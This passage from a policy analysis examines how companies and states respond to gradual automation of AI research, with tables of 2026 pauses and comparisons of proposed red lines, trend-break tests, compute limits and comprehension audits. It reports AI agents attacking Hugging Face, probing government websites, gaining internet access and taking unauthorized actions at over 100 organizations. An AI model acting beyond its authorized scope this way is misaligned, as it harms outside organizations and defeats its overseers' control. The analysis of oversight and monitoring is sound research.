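Girven reports that RAND's programme has run nine crisis scenarios a total of 52 times, with each run lasting two hours. An exercise that short has to open with a crisis. It can't show how officials would behave over several years if AI took over more of the research each month and they never had to make a decision on any particular day.

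### Pauses, delays and promises

In 2026, companies and governments went through something like that slower process, interrupted by accidents. The table lists the main responses from August to November. A "test finding" is something a company learned by evaluating its own model.

| Date | Response | Stated reason or occasion | Sudden or gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks and is holding back its largest run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Incident and test finding |
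| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Came after its models had breached three organizations during tests | Incident |
| Early September | US Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | Incident |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace | AI systems are beginning to improve themselves | Gradual |
| By 15 September | Meta delays a model in its Muse series | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
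| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Incident |
| 25 September | The US announces an AI dialogue and incident channel with China | Risks and benefits of AI in general | No single cause |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Test finding |
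| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | Self-policing by the industry | Unclear |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree that people should take part in military decisions involving AI | Human control in war | No single cause |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes capability thresholds for the industry | Keeping people in control as models improve | Gradual |

All three training pauses followed incidents. The first came after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the August pause, which covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on models intended for release. OpenAI also stopped its best models from doing certain work in its research clusters, then reviewed each task before letting it resume.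 The company said the tighter security had caused significant costs and delays.

The September pause was shorter but covered more of the company's work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a research model that gained limited internet access. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something its agents had done. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

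In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced its own pause, a month after disclosing that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. It also halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber capabilities.

No company appears to have stopped work over a gradual change, such as the growing share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads". In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Daniel O'Connell of the AI testing firm EquiStamp says "there's no single point" at which the shift to AI-written code happens, just more and more places where computers write all the code.

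This fits the salami prediction, but gradualness isn't the only explanation. After an accident, a company can fix what went wrong and resume. A pause over automation would have no such end point, because the automation is working as intended. Incidents also harm outsiders, who can complain to regulators or sue, whereas the harm from automated research mostly lies in the future. For these reasons, companies might respond as weakly to a sudden leap in automation as to a gradual increase.

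Incidents are much easier to prepare for than slow trends, as OpenAI's monitoring rules show. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. The default under uncertainty is therefore to pause, whereas work usually continues when a slow trend is hard to interpret.

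A test can mark a definite point in a gradual change. Astra's cyber skills presumably developed over many weeks of training, but on 7 August OpenAI determined that they might have reached its Critical level. It then extended its monitoring requirement to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 after internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. These cases count against a strong version of the salami objection, since OpenAI responded without waiting for an accident involving those models. But it made its August finding less than three weeks after learning what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and the attack may have made it more cautious about the result.

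The attack also led OpenAI to look for smaller incidents. By late October, after a broad review of its models' activity, it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents. It had not announced anything like 100 pauses. Either most of the incidents seemed too minor to justify one, or OpenAI learned of them only when it looked back. A foreign government that relies on public accidents to alert it would probably miss many of these incidents.

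OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and neither covered all of its research. A laboratory improving its models at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimates Anthropic has been, could stop completely for 25 days and return to its earlier trend within 25 days of resuming. A deterring state that wanted to change the course of AI development would need a much longer interruption.

### Responses to the trend itself

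Some people did treat partial automation as a reason to act, without waiting for a laboratory to hand over all of its research to AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also based its case on the automation of AI research.

Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down and pointed to Meta's delay of its own model, according to ETV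 Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

The trend therefore brought a weaker response than the accidents did. Companies promised to let outsiders watch, but they continued training. The promise still has some value, because observers might prompt stronger measures later if they report something alarming.

The essay is also an imperfect example of a response to gradual change, because a sudden event, the attack on Hugging Face, may have helped its argument succeed. The essay appeared two months after the attack and 12 days after Anthropic's post about its own pause. Readers who had just learned that AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems were probably more willing to consider slowing down.

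METR's finding in November that Anthropic was progressing faster is a purer case of gradual change, because no accident accompanied it. Anthropic does not appear to have paused any training because of the finding. Later that month, OpenAI suggested industry-wide thresholds that would address gradual change directly. These thresholds, Representative Khanna's planned ban, and the 22 leaders' call for a new institution are still only proposals.

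### What the governments did

Three pauses at two companies within about two months are too few to establish a rule, and they were not independent, because after July staff at both companies had good reason to look harder for similar problems. More importantly, these companies were restraining themselves. A company whose agents have attacked another firm pauses partly to protect its reputation and avoid liability, whereas a rival state would weigh the risk of war and might even welcome the accident because it slowed a competitor.

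The White House accord is also a domestic measure. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord has no legal force. On the day he signed it, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. OpenAI had disclosed its second pause days earlier, though the timing alone doesn't show that the pause led to the accord.

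The agreement with China comes closer to the relationship that MAIM describes. Its channel for reporting incidents suits accidents better than trends. The two governments would have something specific to report if an American company's AI agents attacked a Chinese bank, but probably not if AI systems took over another few percent of an American laboratory's research. The governments could still discuss automation in their wider dialogue.

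No government is publicly known to have threatened or disrupted a foreign project because AI was taking over its research. No state had announced a red line on such automation, so the lack of a response doesn't show that small steps got around one. No laboratory is known to have fully automated its research, so even a state that had secretly adopted Hendrycks's red line would not yet have had a reason to act.

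Abecassis asked in 2025 why states, apart from imposing export controls, had not already used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. The United States began broadly restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 in response to a long-term trend, without waiting for an AI accident or a sudden Chinese breakthrough. The restrictions do real harm to a rival but are far less dangerous than an attack. This suggests that gradual change can provoke a state when a relatively safe response is available.

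Sabotage could also have happened without becoming public. A developer might mistake it for faulty hardware, and a government that discovered it might keep quiet to protect its sources or avoid pressure to retaliate. The absence of known attacks is therefore better evidence about open responses to research automation than about secret ones.

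## Triggers designed to catch gradual automation

### What AI researchers think of red lines

The 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) were split on whether red lines on automated research are a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with putting them into practice. The interviews took place in August and September 2025.

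The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers. Of the 25 who accepted, seven had published relevant papers, eight came from workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and ten came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. People already interested in the subject were presumably more likely to accept. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which objections researchers raise than of how many researchers share them.

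One objection is that a more precise red line tends to track the danger less closely, which is the specification problem from the discussion of company thresholds. "Autonomous self-improvement", for example, describes the danger but is hard to measure. A benchmark score is easy to measure, but a laboratory could reach it harmlessly, or become dangerous without reaching it.

One participant also worried about timing, and thought that red lines set too early would hold back useful work, while those set too late would be useless when governments needed them. Another, from a leading AI company, expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might pass it without much happening. Google's figures give this some support. AI was already writing half of the company's new code about a year before Google DeepMind reported that its research had not sped up significantly.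 A government that had drawn its red line at half of new code would have had to attack over a fairly harmless milestone or publicly back down.

Some of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. According to the paper's abstract, almost all participants favoured such measures, but in the results section only five clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds. Both can be true, since a person may want reporting as well as a red line. Of the 20 participants who discussed whether companies would stop releasing their best research models, half expected them to, which would make reports more important. Somebody would still have to decide which reported figures call for a response.

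### One laboratory in five steps

A hypothetical lab makes the triggers easier to compare. The first two shares below roughly match Anthropic's figures for February and August 2026, and the rest is made up.

| Step | Share of research that AI leads | Speed-up over a fixed baseline | Speed-up over the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1 | – |
| 2 | 26% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
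| 4 | 75% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 95% | 4 | 1.7 |

A red line at full automation is never crossed, because people still lead a twentieth of the research at the end. A test for a doubling in speed since the previous step is never triggered either, although the laboratory ends up working four times as fast as it originally did. A test for a doubling in speed from the fixed baseline is triggered at step 4.

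A rolling baseline can miss gradual automation because it resets after each step. A laboratory that became 1.4 times faster at each step would be more than ten times faster after seven steps without ever triggering a test for a twofold increase. Measuring more often makes this worse because each measured step is smaller. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed baseline period for the same reason. If analysts keep updating the normal trend, a continuous acceleration becomes part of it and may never show up as a break.

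Fixed baselines become outdated, because a laboratory in 2030 may be doing work that nobody did in 2024, and few people will remember how long the old work took. Ordinary growth can also set off a trigger that uses a fixed baseline. If more staff and better equipment made a laboratory 15 percent faster every year, its pace would double in five years without any automation. Anterola and colleagues think faster progress might deserve extra safeguards whatever its cause, since it leaves less time to prepare for other dangers. That is a reasonable view for a company's safety policy, but a state that had threatened to attack automated research would find it hard to justify attacking a laboratory that had only hired more people.

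### An earlier line on chips or computing power

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis prefers a line on chip manufacturing or concentrated computing power, which would avoid the need to measure automation. He argues that this line would make both monitoring and denial practical but would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

A low enough limit on computing power would prevent all five steps, but it would require large sacrifices. A limit above what the laboratory already has would require smaller ones but might prevent none of the steps, because the laboratory could hand its research to AI systems running on the chips it owns.

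A numerical limit on chips leaves less room for argument than a phrase like "substantial acceleration", because chips can be counted. But a developer could spread its chips over many small sites or learn to do more with each one. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, a developer could do eight times as much within a fixed limit after three years. The limit would have to keep falling, and the two governments would have to agree on each reduction. False alarms would be common, since most of what a large data centre does may have nothing to do with AI research.

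Bodkin and colleagues cite a narrower proposal by Lifland and others. It would cap the computing power used for research into more capable AI and require companies to wait before using a new model for AI research. The wait would slow the feedback loop directly, but a foreign government could not check either rule from satellite images.

### Safeguards that grow with automation

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) sets out two thresholds that came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Its contributors include researchers at Tsinghua University, Fudan University and Shanghai AI Lab as well as Western organizations, so the thresholds have some support in both China and the West. The thresholds build on a 2024 statement by an international group of scientists that no AI system should improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance".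 Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody had settled what would count as meaningful approval.

A laboratory reaches Threshold One when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Suppose that AI accounts for all of the speed-up in the invented series and that losing half the staff would halve the laboratory's output. Removing AI would then cut output by 41 percent at step 3 and 58 percent at step 4, so the laboratory crosses the threshold at step 4. If the laboratory is short of chips and losing half the staff would cut output by only 30 percent, it crosses at step 3.

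Threshold Two concerns danger as well as automation. AI agents reach it when they can rapidly improve themselves or other systems, for example within a year, until the improved systems could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The improvement must require only a handful of people with generic technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for this threshold and say that AI may never cross it. The invented series can't show whether the laboratory has crossed it, because neither column measures what the improved systems could do.

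Under the proposal, developers should, by Threshold One, understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power. By Threshold Two, they should be telling their home governments about new catastrophic risks and protecting their software against well-resourced thieves. Developers would tighten controls gradually as automation increased, so no single step would have to justify a large response.

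Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". No laboratory will lay off half its researchers to find out whether it has crossed Threshold One, so laboratories would have to estimate the effect and could choose convenient assumptions. A rival would learn nothing from a disclosure made only to the developer's own government. Clymer and colleagues also say that most of the safeguards need more than two years of preparation.

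### A test for a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues' trigger is a pace of improvement five times the old trend for at least three months. It is closer to something a foreign government could use, because it needs only test scores and release dates. An analyst scores a company's leading models, fits a line to the scores from a fixed earlier period to find the normal rate of improvement, and divides the recent rate by the normal one.

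If a company releases models more often than every three months, the analyst compares the newest with an older one. Otherwise, every comparison would cover too short a period to count.

The invented laboratory never crosses this threshold because its speed-up is only fourfold. Anterola and colleagues deliberately chose a lenient multiple that all three leading companies could accept as a minimum, and they let each company adopt a stricter one. The test would catch many small improvements that added up to a large speed-up. Like OpenAI's speed test, it would miss a fully automated laboratory held back by a shortage of chips.

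Delaying a release can change the result substantially. Claude Mythos's ratio of about 2.7 would have been about 1.8 if Anthropic had released the model 60 days later with the same score. Anterola and colleagues suggest outside audits to deal with such delays, but audits would remove the advantage of relying on public data.

Changes in testing could raise false alarms. New models may gain more than old ones from better supporting software or extra computing power during a test, which would make progress look faster than it is. Analysts will also have to add harder tests as models master the existing ones. Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that the slope depends little on the choice of tests, but they want analysts to check this again whenever they add tests.

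### Whether people still understand the research

None of these tests covers an employee who approves every experiment without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for this problem. Independent auditors work inside the company for months. They choose a piece of research and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. Participants may use AI to display their work but not to answer questions.

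At least one person must be able to explain each important part, including how the software works, why the team designed it that way and what the experiments found. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of an AI model beyond what the field already understands. If the team fails, it pauses work on that contribution, and the company pauses any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the company may withdraw earlier releases and suspend the unit's authority to make new ones.

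Bodkin and colleagues give some evidence that people already review code less closely. They studied public code from 224 organizations and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. Regular contributors submitted more code in the later period, with a median increase of 183 percent. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the early 2024 rate on changes with detectable AI help, and to 46 percent on other changes. Fewer comments can also mean cleaner code, and companies may review their private code differently, so this doesn't show that researchers have stopped understanding their work.

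The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If a share *q* of the work would fail and auditors choose *n* pieces at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding a failure. If only a twentieth would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. But if auditors wrongly failed one sound team in a hundred, 90 audits of sound teams would have about a 60 percent chance of producing at least one false failure. It therefore makes sense that a single failure stops one piece of work and only a pattern of failures stops more.

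These audits wouldn't trip at a fixed step in the invented series. A careful laboratory might pass at step 5 and a careless one might fail at step 2, so the audits are a useful check on human control but a poor measure of how fast a rival is advancing.

No laboratory has yet tried the audits. Staff could study for an audit if they knew it was coming, so Bodkin and colleagues want short notice and questions about what people understood when they did the work. A secret project could avoid auditors, though a large one would need computing power that the company normally tracks. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access might be reluctant to fail it. The larger difficulty for a deterring state is that its rival would have to let foreign auditors into its most valuable research or persuade the deterring state to trust someone else's auditors.

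### A ladder of graded responses

A deterring state could also attach small responses to early steps and save large ones for later. For example, it might demand an explanation and regular figures when AI leads 25 percent of a laboratory's research, ask for inspections at 50 percent, and restrict exports at 75 percent. The invented laboratory would first trigger a response at step 2, and Anthropic's published figure would have triggered one in August 2026.

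In MIRI's view, an escalation ladder gives the developing state a chance to back down and lets a deterring state that is unsure what will work try milder measures first. Each measure the deterring state carries out also makes its determination more credible.

An earlier calculation showed that reducing the deterring state's loss from responding doesn't help if the response's chance of success falls as much. A demand for information can be worthwhile even if it doesn't slow the project, because it can help the state recognize a dangerous step later. In the earlier example, where most of the loss came in the last slice, a state with a 50 percent chance of spotting that slice would do best to retaliate at once, with an expected loss of 23.3. If better information raised the chance to 90 percent, the state could wait and reduce its expected loss to 22.1. The information would be worth up to 1.2,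 or about an eighth of the loss from retaliation itself.

A ladder may still fail to deter a company that values automation more than the exports it would lose. The company may accept the penalty and carry on, as several governments did in the territorial cases. It could also describe its work differently to stay just below 50 percent. The deterring state's measures may provoke countermeasures, so that the two sides escalate over a disagreement about definitions. False alarms on the lowest rung do little harm by comparison, because they only lead to an unnecessary question.

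### Leaving the line vague

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without an exact line, but experiments on climate cooperation give some reason to doubt this. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten counters for €0.10 each and up to ten more for €1 each, and every counter paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few counters, everyone in it lost €15.

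The number needed was 150 on average in every version of the game, but players knew it with different degrees of precision:

| Number of counters needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 counters to 20, as Barrett and Dannenberg's model had predicted. An expensive counter costs its buyer a net €0.95, since it pays back €0.05. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width *w*, one more counter reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. Buying it is worthwhile only if 15/*w* is at least 0.95, so *w* can be at most about 15.8.

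Learning more about where a threshold lies partway through helps only somewhat. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Some groups knew at first only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, then received a narrower range halfway through. A range of $108 to $132 improved cooperation, though not reliably, while a range of $84 to $156 did not. Uncertainty about the size of the loss seems to matter less. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups still cooperated when they didn't know exactly how bad the catastrophe would be. If the same holds for deterrence, a state could safely leave its response vague but should be clearer about what would provoke it.

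Deterrence may differ, however. The students failed partly because each hoped the others would pay, whereas a government can restrain all the laboratories on its territory. If it leaves the decision to the companies, they face a similar incentive, since each gains from its own automation while all share the risk of a foreign response. A deterring state can also warn its rival or adjust its red line, neither of which is possible with the climate. And the students chose their contributions all at once, while a state developing AI can take one step, see what happens and decide again.

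This last difference can make ambiguity more effective. Suppose a developing state gains 8 from each of 20 steps but loses 100 if it crosses a hidden line, which is equally likely to lie at any step. The first step carries a one-in-20 risk. If nothing happens, the risk rises to one in 19, then one in 18. After eight safe steps, the ninth carries a one-in-12 risk. The expected loss of 8.3 now exceeds the gain of 8, so the state stops. But it has a 40 percent chance of crossing the line before then. A clearly announced line at the ninth step would have stopped it in the same place without a confrontation.

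Vagueness about where the line is can restrain a rival, but the result also depends on the developing state being sure that a line exists. If the state starts out thinking there is an even chance that the threat is a bluff, each unanswered step makes a bluff seem more likely. The risk that the twentieth step crosses the line is then only one in 21, for an expected loss of 4.8, and the state never has a reason to stop.

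### False alarms and misses

The triggers differ in what they could miss and in what might set them off falsely:

| Trigger | Where the invented series trips it | What it could miss | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Never | Research that people approve without understanding | A small, harmless automated project |
| Twofold speed-up over the previous step | Never | Any steady acceleration | One unusually good model |
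| Fivefold break in trend for three months | Never | A fourfold speed-up | A change in testing |
| Twofold speed-up over a fixed baseline | Step 4 | Automation that leaves the pace unchanged | Growth in staff or equipment |
| Threshold One | Step 3 or 4 | Dependence that the company underestimates | Pessimistic assumptions about losing AI |
| Ladder starting at 25% | Step 2 | Work that the company reclassifies | Many simple tasks that AI leads |
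| Limit on computing power | Depends on the limit | Automation on existing chips | A data centre for ordinary services |
| Comprehension audits | Depends on the staff | Fast research that people still understand | A sound team that performs badly |

Measurement errors make even the fixed twofold test less tidy than it looks. Suppose that estimates of the speed-up follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is slightly more precise than METR's estimate from a year of Anthropic's scores. The deterring state can then choose among several rules:

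| Rule for responding | Chance of a false alarm at step 3 | Chance of missing step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate of at least 2 | 16% | 9% |
| Two estimates, both at least 2 | 3% | 17% |
| One estimate of at least 2.5 | Under 1% | 63% |

All three rules would almost certainly catch step 5, but by then AI would be leading 95 percent of the research. A 16 percent chance of a false alarm may be acceptable if the response is a request for inspections, but it would be reckless if the response is an attack on a data centre. A second estimate is an easy precaution only if it comes from different evidence. If both estimates rely on the same flawed test scores, they will probably both be wrong.
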